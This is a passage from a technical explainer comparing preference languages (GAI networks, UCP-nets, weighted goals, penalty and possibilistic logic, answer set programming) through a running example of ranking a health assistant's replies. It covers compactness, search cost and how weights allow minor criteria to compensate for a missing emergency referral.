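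Numbers can also express tradeoffs that statements of importance cannot. In *GAI-Networks*, Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz describe a train passenger who would pay a slightly higher fare to avoid a smoking car, but not a much higher one. Declaring a smoke-free car more important than the fare would commit the passenger to paying even the highest fare. If a smoke-free car instead added 2 points and each step up in fare subtracted 1, the passenger would accept an increase of one step but not of four.

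The other main example is a diner who cares most about matching the wine to the main course. One table gives 6 to meat with red wine, 4 to fish with white, 2 to meat with white and 0 to fish with red. A second adds 1 for ice cream after meat or cake after fish. The preferences about wine and main course depend on each other, as in a cyclic CP-net, but the two tables still rank all eight menus. However, people with no view on whether fish with white wine beats meat with white wine must enter numbers that rank the two or make them equal.

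The assistant's tables hold eight numbers, as many as a plain list of the eight utilities would. Tables save space when there are more attributes. A chain of 20 yes/no attributes, each sharing a table with the next, needs 19 tables of four numbers, or 76 numbers in total, while a plain list needs 1,048,576. Braziunas and Boutilier use a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. Its utility takes 378 numbers in 13 tables, none of which covers more than five attributes. The GAI form can express any utility, since one table may cover all the attributes, but it is compact only when each table covers few of them.

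### Finding the best reply

To compare two outcomes, a program adds up the table entries for each. Finding the best outcome is harder, because the largest entries in different tables may require different values of a shared attribute. This is the reverse of CP-nets, where finding the best outcome is easy and comparing two outcomes is hard. Gonzales and Perny, in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, work through a problem with eight attributes and six tables. The largest entries add up to 49, but they conflict, and the best possible outcome scores 44.

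*GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2005; first presented in 2004) arranges the tables in a graph called a GAI network. Each node is the group of attributes in one table. Each edge joins two overlapping groups and is labelled with the attributes they share. If two groups have an attribute in common, some path between them must run only through groups that also contain it. A GAI network with no loops is a junction tree, a structure that researchers already used to calculate probabilities. The assistant's tree has two nodes, {R, D} and {D, T}, joined by an edge labelled D.

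A method called variable elimination finds the best outcome by removing attributes one after another. For each setting of the attributes that remain, it keeps only the best value that the removed ones can add:

1. Remove tips. If the reply is detailed, the best entry in u₂ is 1, with tips. If it is brief, the best entry is also 1, without tips. The program stores both choices.
2. Add these values to u₁. The four entries become 11 for a brief referral, 9 for a detailed referral, 3 for a detailed reply without a referral and 1 for a brief one without.
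3. Take the largest entry, 11. The best reply has a referral and is brief.
4. Look up the stored choice for brief replies, which is no tips.

The result is the one-line instruction to call an ambulance. In the 20-attribute chain, the program would work from one end to the other, going through the 76 entries rather than the million outcomes.

The same method can check a specification before anyone trains a system on it. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a reply without a referral can outrank one with a referral. A program fixes "no referral" and finds the highest possible total, 3. It then fixes "referral" and finds the lowest, 8. Every reply with a referral therefore outranks every reply without one by at least 5 points.

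It makes sense to repeat the check after every edit. Suppose the designers add six minor criteria, such as a polite tone, worth one point each. A reply that meets all six but has no referral can then score 3 + 6 = 9, beating a reply that refers the patient but meets none of the six and scores 8. This effect, in which meeting enough less important criteria makes up for failing an important one, is called compensation. Any sum allows it unless the values prevent it, and nobody would notice it by reading the six new tables separately.

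### When the search becomes expensive

Suppose a length limit rules out replies that contain both a referral and tips. A program can represent this as a third table, over R and T, with minus infinity for the forbidden combination and 0 for the others. The three groups {R, D}, {D, T} and {R, T} now form a loop, and no tree of these groups meets the condition on shared attributes. The program has to merge groups until a tree is possible, which here leaves a single group of all three attributes. Its table has one entry for each of the eight outcomes, so the decomposition no longer saves anything.

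Gonzales and colleagues show that the running time grows with the total number of entries in the merged groups, or clusters. A cluster of k yes/no attributes has 2ᵏ entries, so the largest cluster usually determines the running time. For example, if 900 yes/no attributes form a 30-by-30 grid and each pair of neighbours shares a table, the specification needs only 6,960 numbers. But every way of merging the groups into a tree produces a cluster of at least 31 attributes, which has more than two billion entries.

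The effect was also large in their experiments, which used random problems with 15 attributes of ten values each and 20 tables over pairs of attributes. Finding the best outcome took 4 milliseconds on average, and listing the best hundred took 14. After they added 20 constraints, finding the best outcome took about 1.3 seconds, roughly 300 times as long.

Finding the best outcome of a GAI utility is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The hardness follows from turning a logical formula into tables. A clause such as "x or y or not z" becomes a table over three attributes, with a 0 for the one combination that makes the clause false and a 1 for the other seven. The tables then add up to the number of true clauses, so the best outcome's total equals the number of clauses exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the whole formula. Gonzales and colleagues use similar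 clause tables to prove a related result about finding a compromise between several people.

The hospital's check requires solving this problem because it covers every possible reply. When a policy is trained on a GAI utility, the program only has to score the replies that the policy writes. A large specification with many overlapping tables could therefore need little computation to use as a reward and a great deal to verify.

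### UCP-nets

*UCP-Networks*, a 2001 paper (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013), combines the two languages. A UCP-net has the graph of a CP-net, but the rows of its tables contain numbers, and an outcome's utility is the sum of one entry per attribute. The numbers must also respect the all-else-equal preferences that the graph implies.

For the assistant, a referral could be worth 8 points, the preferred length 2, the preferred choice about tips 1, and each alternative 0. The possible totals are again 11, 10, 9, 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

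Not all numbers are allowed. Adding a referral to a detailed reply gains the points for the referral but loses the points for length, because the reply is then the wrong length. If a referral were worth only 1 point, the change would lower the total, which contradicts the row that ranks a referral as always better. Each attribute must therefore dominate its children, which means improving it must gain at least as much as its children can lose as a result. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. They also give a simpler test, sufficient but not necessary, which checks that the smallest difference an attribute can make is at least the sum of the largest differences its children can make. The assistant's numbers pass, because 8 is at least 2 and 2 is at least 1.

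When a network meets this condition, the one-pass method for CP-nets finds the best outcome in time proportional to the size of the network, however large the clusters would be. Comparing two outcomes still takes only addition.

The condition applies only between parents and children, so it doesn't guarantee that the most important attribute always decides the ranking. Values of 4, 3 and 2 also meet the condition, since 4 is at least 3 and 3 is at least 2, but they rank one reply without a referral above one with a referral. To rank every reply with a referral above every reply without one, a designer has to make the referral worth more than length and tips combined.

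Some utilities don't fit a UCP-net. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of two yes/no attributes where having both is worth 9, having neither is worth 8, having only the second is worth 2, and having only the first is worth 1. The preferred value of each attribute depends on the other, so each would have to be the other's parent. Merging the two attributes into one solves the problem, as it often does for cyclic CP-nets. Engel and Wellman consider the dominance requirement a limit on where UCP-nets apply.

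### Reading the tables

The tables are short enough to print, but their individual entries can mislead. Take the assistant's two tables, subtract 3 from both "detailed" entries in u₁, and add 3 to both "detailed" entries in u₂:

| u₁ after the shift | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10 | 5 |
| No referral | 0 | −1 |

| u₂ after the shift | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | 0 | 4 |
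| No tips | 1 | 3 |

Every detailed reply loses 3 points in one table and gains 3 in the other, so all eight totals stay the same. But the bottom row of u₁ now seems to favor brief replies when there is no referral, which is the opposite of what the designers want. Braziunas and Boutilier say utility can "flow" between tables through the attributes they share. The same total utilities can be split between the tables in infinitely many ways.

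Some comparisons stay the same under every shift. Tips appear only in u₂, so for a fixed length, the difference between the two rows of u₂ is always the effect of adding tips, which is plus 1 in a detailed reply and minus 1 in a brief one. For the same reason, u₁ alone is enough to find the effect of a referral at each length. Length appears in both tables, so a reader has to add the changes in both to find its effect.

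A fixed reference outcome removes the ambiguity. Take the brief reply with no referral and no tips as the reference, and define u₁ as the total utility of a reply without tips. With a referral, u₁ is 11 for a brief reply and 8 for a detailed one. Without a referral, it is 1 for a brief reply and 2 for a detailed one. Then define u₂ as the change in utility from adding tips, which is −1 for a brief reply and +1 for a detailed one. Replies without tips have a u₂ of 0. These definitions use only the totals, so the original and shifted tables lead to the same result. Gonzales and Perny prove a similar result for any tree of tables: fixing a reference outcome and setting certain entries to zero makes the remaining entries unique except for the unit of measurement. A different reference gives different tables, so a specification should state which one it uses.

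Even then, some attributes have no single weight. A referral, for example, is worth 10 points in a brief reply and 6 in a detailed one. To interpret an entry, a reader must keep in mind the attributes in its table and the reference values of all attributes that share a table with them. In a long chain, that is at most four attributes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) cites consumer research that found people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at a time. Some tables in the paper's car-rental problem cover five attributes, not counting neighbours.

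## Weighted logical goals

Weighted goals state directly what the designers want, whereas a reader of a GAI table has to infer it from the numbers listed for every combination of the table's attributes. Each goal is a logical formula with a weight, and a set of goals is called a goal base. *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, 2006) defines an outcome's utility as the sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies.

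The formulas combine yes/no attributes, which logicians call atoms, using "and", "or" and "not". The health assistant needs three goals:

- R, weight 8. The reply refers the person to emergency care.
- Exactly one of R and D, weight 2. The reply is brief if it refers and detailed if it does not.
- D and T agree, weight 1. The reply has tips if it is detailed and none if it is brief.

| Reply | R | Exactly one of R and D | D and T agree | Total |
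|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, ¬D, ¬T | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| R, ¬D, T | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| R, D, T | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| R, D, ¬T | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| ¬R, D, T | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ¬R, D, ¬T | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ¬R, ¬D, ¬T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬R, ¬D, T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The GAI tables gave the same eight totals, but here each line matches one of the designers' three original preferences, so the hospital can compare the two lists directly.

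"Exactly one of" and "agree" are abbreviations. The first stands for "(R and not D) or (D and not R)". In *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) use only "and", "or" and "not", but note that allowing these two abbreviations in general formulas would not change their results.

### Which formulas give which utilities

If every goal is a single atom or its negation, a goal base can express all additive utilities and no others. Each goal adds a fixed amount for one attribute, whatever the others are. Conversely, any additive utility is a constant plus one amount per attribute. Giving an atom and its negation the same weight produces the constant, since exactly one of the two is always true.

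Longer formulas allow interactions. A utility is k-additive if one can assign a number to each set of at most k atoms so that every outcome's utility is the sum of the numbers for the sets whose atoms are all true in it. A conjunction such as "R and D" holds exactly when all its atoms are true. The definition therefore already describes a goal base made of conjunctions of at most k atoms, plus a constant. Chevaleyre and colleagues show that other formulas over at most k atoms add nothing to this, because two rules convert them into conjunctions:

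- A goal "A and not B" with weight w has the same effect as A with weight w and "A and B" with weight −w.
- A goal "A or B" with weight w has the same effect as A and B with weight w each and "A and B" with weight −w. If both are true, the total is w + w − w = w.

Neither rule brings new atoms into a formula. Applied to the assistant's three goals, they give a constant of 1 and these weights:

| Formula | R | D | T | R and D | D and T |
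|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 2 |

No formula has more than two atoms, so the utility is 2-additive. For yes/no attributes, this is the same as a GAI utility whose tables each cover at most two attributes. Every utility is k-additive if k is the total number of atoms.

This list of conjunctions is unique, whereas GAI tables can split the same utility in infinitely many ways. The outcome with no true atoms determines the constant, the outcomes with one true atom then determine the weights of the single atoms, and so on. Two teams could therefore check whether they agree by converting their specifications to this form. But the form is harder to read. Tips improve a detailed reply by 1, which the reader finds only by adding the weight of −1 for T to the 2 for "D and T". On its own, the −1 looks like a general objection to tips.

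Restrictions on signs give guarantees that a reader can check by eye. If all weights are positive and no formula contains "not", the utility is monotone, meaning that making another atom true never lowers it. This holds because every true formula stays true. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that every non-negative monotone utility has a goal base of this kind. In their example, one attribute alone is worth 2, another alone is worth 5, and the two together are worth 6. The goals are "first or second" with weight 2, "second" with weight 3, and "first and second" with weight 1. The general construction also matches the single attributes first, then adds whatever is missing for pairs, triples and larger sets.

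The assistant's utility is not monotone, since adding tips to the best reply lowers it from 11 to 10. Any goal base for it must contain a negation or a negative weight. In the three-goal version, the negations are inside "exactly one of" and "agree".

With positive weights and unrestricted formulas, designers can express any non-negative utility function by writing a formula that fully describes each outcome and giving it that outcome's utility as its weight. Clauses, which join terms with "or", cannot express all of these functions with positive weights. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it has both of two attributes and 0 otherwise. Any clause that is true when both are present is also true in some other outcome, so a positive weight on it would raise the value of an outcome that should be worth 0.

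### Why a flat list of weights is not enough

A simpler specification, with one weight for each attribute, would not work. As with the additive formula, the weight of T would have to be positive for detailed replies and negative for brief ones. A second weight on "not T" does not help, because only the difference between the two weights affects the ranking.

This proof uses only the order of the replies, so no flat list can even rank them correctly. The preference about length causes the same contradiction. Whatever weights the designers choose, the list gets at least six of the 28 pairs wrong, and in each of those pairs either both replies refer or neither does.

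The designers could get around this by adding a fourth attribute, "the use of tips suits the length", with its own weight. A rubric can contain such lines too. But the formula is then expressed only in the wording of a criterion, so a judge has to apply it and no program can reason about it.

Interactions can also change which outcome is best. Lang's *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning* describes a department that may hire up to three of five candidates. Individually, A, B, C, D and E are worth 6, 4, 2, 10 and 8 points. Hiring B or C adds 5, because only they can teach logic, and hiring A or C adds 6, because only they can teach databases. Hiring A with B subtracts 3, as does hiring D with E, because each pair would end up in the same research group. Considering only the individual scores, the department would choose A, D and E, but that team totals 27 points and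 has nobody who can teach logic. The best team is A, C and D with 29 points, even though C has the lowest individual score.

Lang's slides give a different winner, the team of C, D and E, with 31 points. The correct total is 28, because the slides omit the 3-point deduction for hiring D with E. A reader can find this error by adding up nine short lines, which is an advantage over a reward model, but the error also shows that even an expert can misidentify the best outcome of a nine-line specification.

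Lang writes in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* that compact preference languages preserve "a good readability" and so stay close to how people express preferences in ordinary language. Chevaleyre and colleagues, including Lang, acknowledge that researchers have rarely studied how well preference languages match the way people think about their preferences.

### Length and search

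A utility function can be short in one kind of formula and very long in another. Suppose a reply earns a point if it has at least one of 20 desirable properties. A single clause expresses this. If negation is allowed, two goals also work, a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 for "none of the 20". Conjunctions of atoms alone require a goal for every non-empty set of properties, 1,048,575 in all, with weight 1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size. This conjunctive form is unique, so no shorter one exists.

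Some preferences require a long list of goals if each goal must be a conjunction, even when the conjunctions may contain negations. Suppose a reply must meet ten requirements and can meet each of them in either of two ways. One formula with 20 atoms states this, but Uckelman and colleagues prove that a list of conjunctions with positive weights needs at least 1,024 goals. They also show that allowing negative weights does not remove the difference in length between conjunctions and unrestricted formulas, using the example of a utility that depends on whether the number of true atoms is odd or even.

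Scoring a given reply is easy in all these languages, since a program only has to check each goal once. Finding the best outcome is easy in two cases. If every goal is an atom or a negated atom, the program makes an atom true when it has more weight than its negation and false otherwise. If all weights are positive and no formula contains "not", the program makes every atom true.

Almost every other case is hard. Uckelman and colleagues show that deciding whether any outcome reaches a given total is NP-complete even when each goal has only two atoms. (A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and its "yes" answers have short proofs.) When every goal is a clause with weight 1, the problem is to decide whether some outcome satisfies at least a given number of clauses. This standard problem, called MaxSAT, is NP-hard even when each clause has two terms, although a program can quickly tell whether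 all such clauses can be true together.

Conjunctions of two atoms are just as hard if negative weights are allowed. A program can replace the clause "p or q", worth 1, with the goals "p" (worth 1), "q" (worth 1) and "p and q" (worth −1) without changing any total. A fast method for these goals would therefore solve MaxSAT quickly too. Conversely, developers can give a goal base of clauses to existing MaxSAT solvers. When the goals form a chain, as the assistant's do, variable elimination works as well as it does for GAI tables.

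In *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals*, Uckelman and Endriss conclude that no goal language is at once fully expressive, as short as possible and easy to search, so designers have to decide what to give up.

### Compensation

As with GAI tables, meeting enough minor criteria can compensate for a missing referral. Suppose the designers add nine independent criteria, such as a polite tone and plain wording, worth 1 each. A detailed reply with tips and no referral can score 2 + 1 + 9 = 12, while the one-line instruction to call an ambulance scores only 11 if it meets none of the nine. The detailed reply loses 8 points by omitting the referral but gains 9 from the minor criteria. This can happen even if each weight is reasonable on its own and the designers are right that a referral matters eight times as much as a polite tone.

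The best reply overall still refers the person, and with all nine criteria it scores 20. Compensation matters, as the gaps in a CP-net do, when a constraint rules out the best reply or a policy in training has not yet produced it. Some of the remaining replies that leave out the referral then score higher than some that include it.

One remedy is to give the referral more weight than all the other goals combined. Their weights currently total 12, so 13 is enough, but the designers must recalculate whenever they add a criterion. Another is to cap the credit for minor criteria by replacing the nine goals with four, each with weight 1: "at least one of the nine", "at least two", "at least three" and "at least four". The minor criteria then never add more than 4 points, however long the list becomes, and the worst reply with a referral scores 8, one point more than the best reply without one.

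Compensation between goals is sometimes desirable. The train passenger who would pay a little more to avoid a smoking car, but not a lot more, wants this kind of tradeoff. But a weighted sum allows it for every goal, including those the designers did not mean to trade off.

### Penalties

Weighted goals grew out of penalty logic, which assigns a penalty for violating each formula. *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex, 2013; first published in 1994) scores an outcome by adding up the penalties for the formulas it violates. For the assistant's three goals, a reply's total penalty is always 11 minus its utility, so penalties and utilities rank replies the same way and allow the same compensation between goals.

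Penalty logic also allows an infinite penalty, which makes a formula inviolable. If the referral has one, no number of minor criteria can make up for its absence. But all four replies without a referral then have the same infinite total penalty, so the specification no longer ranks the detailed one with tips above the brief one with tips. If all of a policy's replies lack a referral, the scores give it no signal about how to improve. If the designers mark two contradictory formulas as inviolable, every outcome has an infinite total penalty and the specification expresses no preference at all.

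Chetcuti-Sperandio and Lagrue (2008), in *How to Choose Weightings to Avoid Collisions in a Restricted Penalty Logic*, say that the finite weights experts supply are "often artificial" unless they measure something that really adds up, such as money. They show how much the weights can matter with an example of three conflicting goals, which are, from most to least important, to include both of two items, to leave out the first, and to leave out the second.

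| Penalties, in order of importance | Cost of including both | Cost of including neither | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | both |
| 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 4 | neither |

The goals have the same order of importance in all three rows, but each row leads to a different answer. A reviewer who checks only whether the order looks sensible would approve all three. Consecutive weights (1, 2, 3 and so on) produce many ties, though they seem a natural choice. With 17 goals weighted from 1 to 17, Chetcuti-Sperandio and Lagrue count 2,410 different sets of violations whose weights add up to exactly 76.

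Overlapping goals also make a specification harder to read. If the designers add the goal "the reply mentions an ambulance or a hospital" with weight 4, and every reply with a referral satisfies it, then a referral is in effect worth 12 compared with a reply that mentions neither, even though 12 appears nowhere in the specification.

### Priorities instead of sums

Designers can avoid compensation by not adding the weights. Uckelman and Endriss (2008), in *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*, study goal bases in which an outcome's utility is the weight of the most valuable goal it satisfies. Possibilistic logic looks at violations instead, and *Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases* (2013) describes how it ranks outcomes by the most important formula they violate. Under a sum, rewarding satisfied goals and penalising violated ones give the same ranking. Without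 addition they do not, as the assistant's replies show:

| Reply | Sum | Maximum | Most important goal violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, ¬D, ¬T | 11 | 8 | none |
| R, ¬D, T | 10 | 8 | tips |
| R, D, T | 9 | 8 | length |
| R, D, ¬T | 8 | 8 | length |
| ¬R, D, T | 3 | 2 | referral |
| ¬R, D, ¬T | 2 | 2 | referral |
| ¬R, ¬D, ¬T | 1 | 1 | referral |
| ¬R, ¬D, T | 0 | 0 | referral |

(The last entry under "Maximum" assumes that a reply satisfying no goal is worth 0.)

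If a reply's score is the maximum weight among the goals it satisfies, a reply without a referral can't score above 2, however many extra criteria worth 1 each it meets. Scores are easy to explain because a single goal accounts for each one. The best possible score is also easy to find, since it is the largest weight of any goal that can be satisfied. But once a reply refers the person to emergency care, nothing else affects its score, so a four-paragraph referral scores as well as a one-line instruction.

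Designers can still get the original eight totals by taking the maximum, but they need a longer specification. Every utility that occurs must then be the weight of some goal, so they need at least eight goals instead of three. For 20 attributes worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they need 20 goals if they sum the weights and more than a million if they take the maximum.

In possibilistic logic, too, meeting lower-priority goals cannot make up for breaking a higher-priority one. The specification needs only an order of priority, which is useful because, as *Towards a possibilistic handling of preferences* notes, people cannot always state a utility function directly. Changing the weights without changing their order does not affect the ranking, so the three rows of penalties above would all give the same answer. A reviewer can explain any verdict by pointing to one broken goal.

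Its weakness appears at the bottom of the table, where the four replies that lack a referral all tie. *Merging Knowledge Bases in Possibilistic Logic by Lexicographic Aggregation* (Qi, Du and colleagues, 2012) refers to a well-known "drowning effect" in possibilistic logic. In a ranking of outcomes, this means that one serious violation makes all less important goals irrelevant. It would matter in an example from *Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases*. Someone enjoys sunbathing and windsurfing, and above all dislikes wind without sun. Less important goals rule out wind without sea, sea without wind, and having neither sun nor sea. On a windy day without sun, the top goal fails, so the day ranks the same with or without sea, although with sea the person could at least go windsurfing.

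A lexicographic order avoids drowning. It compares two outcomes on the most important goal first and moves to the next goal only if they tie. The assistant's weights of 8, 2 and 1 produce such an order because each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. In general, weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on turn a sum into a strict order of priority. Chetcuti-Sperandio and Lagrue point out that these weights remove compensation entirely, and give an example with five goals in which the best outcome violates three while another violates only one.

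Designers can also combine the two approaches. If the nine minor criteria keep a weight of 1 each and the goals for tips, length and referral have weights of 10, 20 and 40, the minor criteria can compensate for one another but never for one of the three larger goals. Designers who add a tenth minor criterion must raise the larger weights again, unless the language has separate priority levels, as answer set programming does.

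## Preferences in answer set programming

In answer set programming, a program is a list of rules, and software called a solver searches for sets of facts that fit them. Each of these answer sets is one solution to the problem that the program describes. Designers can put goals on separate priority levels, so that no number of lower-level goals can outweigh one on a higher level. The language can also express hard rules, exceptions and background facts, so the same program can describe which replies are possible and which are better.

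### Rules, "not" and answer sets

A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right:

```
urgent :- chest_pain, not explained.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". A case is urgent if the person has chest pain and "explained" does not hold. According to Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, "not" is true of a statement when the program's rules cannot derive it, so nobody has to prove that the pain is unexplained. This reading, called default negation, lets designers write a general rule first and add exceptions later. A rule without conditions is a fact. A rule without a conclusion is a hard constraint, which rules out every answer set in which all its conditions hold.

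Default negation makes some conclusions depend on the absence of others, so a solver cannot simply apply the rules from top to bottom. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, the owner of an old donkey sells it unless it is a musician, and it is a musician unless the owner sells it. One can test a candidate set of facts by deleting every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, dropping the remaining "not" conditions, and working out what follows. The candidate is an answer set if the facts that follow are exactly the ones it contains.

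In one candidate, the owner sells the donkey and it is not a musician. The musician rule is removed, the other rule becomes "the owner sells an old donkey", and the candidate follows. The candidate in which the donkey is a musician and is not sold passes in the same way. If the donkey is both sold and a musician, both rules are removed and neither fact follows. If it is neither, both facts follow. These last two candidates fail, so the program has two answer sets.

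Three lines generate all the possible replies of the health assistant:

```
{refers}.
{detailed}.
{tips}.
```

The braces mark a free choice, so the solver may include each fact or leave it out. This gives eight answer sets, one for each reply. If a length limit leaves no room for both a referral and tips, designers add the hard constraint `:- refers, tips.`, which leaves six answer sets.

### Weak constraints

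A weak constraint looks like a hard one, but an answer set may break it at a cost. *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (2026) describes this as the standard way to express optimisation problems in the language. The assistant's preferences take five lines:

```
:~ not refers.                [8@1, referral]
:~ refers, detailed.          [2@1, length]
:~ not refers, not detailed.  [2@1, length]
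:~ detailed, not tips.        [1@1, tips]
:~ not detailed, tips.        [1@1, tips]
```

In each bracket, the number before the @ is the penalty, the number after it is the priority level, and the word is a label. The first line gives a missing referral a penalty of 8 at level 1. A second version keeps the same conditions but changes the brackets to `[1@3, referral]`, `[1@2, length]` and `[1@1, tips]`.

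*ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the common standard for answer set programming, including how to determine the best answer set. The solver adds up the penalties at each level. One answer set beats another if its total is lower at some level and the two have equal totals at every higher level.

| Reply | Cost, one level | Costs at levels 3, 2, 1 |
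|---|---|---|
| R, ¬D, ¬T | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| R, ¬D, T | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| R, D, T | 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| R, D, ¬T | 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| ¬R, D, T | 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| ¬R, D, ¬T | 9 | 1, 0, 1 |
| ¬R, ¬D, ¬T | 10 | 1, 1, 0 |
| ¬R, ¬D, T | 11 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both versions give the same order until the designers add nine minor criteria, each with a penalty of 1 if unmet. In the one-level version, as with weighted goals, a detailed reply with tips but no referral then beats the one-line instruction to call an ambulance if the reply meets all nine and the instruction meets none. In the other version, the designers put the minor criteria at level 0, so the penalties from level 3 down to level 0 are 1, 0, 0, 0 for the reply and 0, 0, 0, 9 for the instruction. The instruction wins because its penalty at level 3 is lower, and it would still win with 900 minor criteria.

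Penalties within a level still add up, and the replies without a referral keep their order, which they would lose under an infinite penalty. But goals at different levels can't be traded off against each other, even to a limited extent, so goals like the train passenger's have to share a level.

Weights alone can express any ranking that levels can. *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* converts levels to weights by multiplying the penalties at each level by a large enough factor. Levels are useful because software recalculates these factors after every edit, so designers do not have to.

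The labels in the brackets can mislead readers because, under the ASP-Core-2 standard, entries with the same cost, level and label count only once. If the designers leave the labels off the nine minor criteria, a reply that fails all nine has a total cost of 1, the same as a reply that fails one. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) gives an example in which removing the labels changes the winner. Four weak constraints have negative costs, which act as rewards: 1 for *a*, 1 for *b*, 1 for having both, and 2 for *c*. With labels, the answer set containing *a* and *b* wins with a total reward of 3. Without labels, its three identical rewards merge into one, and *c* wins. The solver DLV, which Leone, Pfeifer and colleagues describe in *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, uses an older notation without labels in which every broken constraint counts separately, so a reader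 has to know which dialect a specification uses.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a program called ILASP to learn weak constraints from a neural network's choices, so people do not have to write them by hand.

### Ordered disjunction

Weak constraints require numbers, or at least levels. Ordered disjunction needs neither. Brewka, in *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction*, first presented in 2002, adds a connective × to the conclusions of rules. "A × B" means A if possible, otherwise B. The assistant's preferences become:

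1. referral × no referral
2. brief × detailed, if there is a referral
3. detailed × brief, if there is no referral
4. tips × no tips, if the reply is detailed
5. no tips × tips, if the reply is brief

An answer set satisfies a rule to degree 1 if it contains the first option, to degree 2 if it contains only the second, and so on. A rule whose condition does not hold counts as satisfied to degree 1. Brewka considers adding up the degrees, but objects that this treats second-best options in different rules as equally bad. Instead, one answer set is preferred to another if it satisfies to degree 1 every rule that the other does, and at least one more. If both satisfy the same rules to degree 1, the comparison moves to degree 2.

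Only the one-line instruction to call an ambulance satisfies all five rules to degree 1, so the best reply is the same as before. But the order settles only 13 of the 28 pairs, whereas the CP-net settled 27. It does not even rank a detailed reply with tips and a referral above the same reply without the referral. The first satisfies rule 2 only to degree 2, because it is detailed when it should be brief, and the second satisfies rule 1 only to degree 2.

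In a CP-net, "all else being equal" means that the other attributes stay the same, while in Brewka's language it means that the two answer sets satisfy the other rules equally well. Adding a referral to a detailed reply leaves its length unchanged, but that length is no longer the preferred one, so the two replies no longer satisfy the other rules equally well. Translating five preferences line by line from one language to the other will lose more than half of the comparisons.

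Other ways of combining the degrees settle more pairs, but not always as the designers would want. Suppose replies must be detailed and have room for a referral or tips, but not both. The reply with a referral has two rules at degree 2, those for length and tips, while the reply with tips has only the referral rule at degree 2. Under Brewka's definition they are incomparable. If the program counts rules at degree 1, the reply with tips wins, even though it has no referral. Faber, Tompits and Woltran, in *Notions of Strong Equivalence for Logic Programs with Ordered Disjunction*, give a program with four answer sets. Three are best under Pareto comparison, which requires an answer set to be better on some rule and worse on none. Two are best under Brewka's definition, and one if the program counts rules. The five rules do not specify which method the solver will use.

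### Separate preference programs

A rule with × both creates the options and ranks them. In 2003, Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński proposed answer set optimization, in which one program generates the answer sets and another ranks them. For the assistant, the three choice lines would form the first program, and the second would contain rules such as "brief > detailed, if there is a referral". The hospital could then replace the preferences without changing which replies are possible.

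The original form combines the rules by Pareto comparison, which for the assistant settles the same 13 pairs as before. A version with ranked rules compares answer sets on the highest rank first. If the rule for referral ranks highest, those for length next and those for tips lowest, this version produces the full order of the eight replies.

A rule that lists only some of the possibilities can rank an unlisted one as highly as its best option. If a rule prefers citing a clinical guideline to citing a textbook, a reply that cites neither gets degree 1, the same as one that cites the guideline, because the method treats the rule as irrelevant to that reply. Designers who want to penalise missing citations have to add "no citation" as a third option. Ordered disjunction does not have this problem, because every answer set must contain one of the listed options.

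### asprin

The system asprin, which the 2015 paper *asprin* introduced, lets users choose how to compare answer sets and define new methods of their own. Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Preferences in Answer Set Programming*, give the full account. A user names a preference, gives it a type, and lists what it applies to. Simple types include the lowest total weight, the fewest violations, and "subset", under which one answer set beats another only if its violations are a proper part of the other's. Other types combine named preferences. If the designers have declared preferences called referral, length and tips, they can put them in strict order of priority:

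```
#preference(all, lexico){ 3::**referral; 2::**length; 1::**tips }.
#optimize(all).
```

Changing `lexico` to `pareto` and removing the numbers would give the three preferences equal standing. The keyword in the specification sets how the preferences are combined, a choice that ordered disjunction leaves to the solver.

Behind each type is a small logic program that takes two answer sets and determines whether the first is better. The solver uses it in a loop:

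1. Find any answer set.
2. Search for an answer set that is better than the current one.
3. If there is one, make it the current one and repeat step 2. If there is none, the current one is optimal.

In the assistant example, the solver might start with the worst reply, then find the detailed reply with tips and no referral, and then the one-line instruction. It then searches for a better reply and fails, which proves that the instruction is the best. Unlike an improving flip in a CP-net, a step may change several attributes at once. A user can stop the loop early and keep the best answer set found so far.

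Brewka and colleagues prove that several of the types in asprin's library are correct, but whoever defines a new type is responsible for the correctness of its program. Someone reviewing a specification that uses a new type therefore has to check the method of comparison as well as the preferences.

### How hard it is to find the best answer set

Scoring a given reply is easy with weak constraints like the assistant's. A program replaces the three choice lines with facts about the reply and adds up the penalties. As with GAI tables, it is hard to search all possible replies, for example to check a specification before training.

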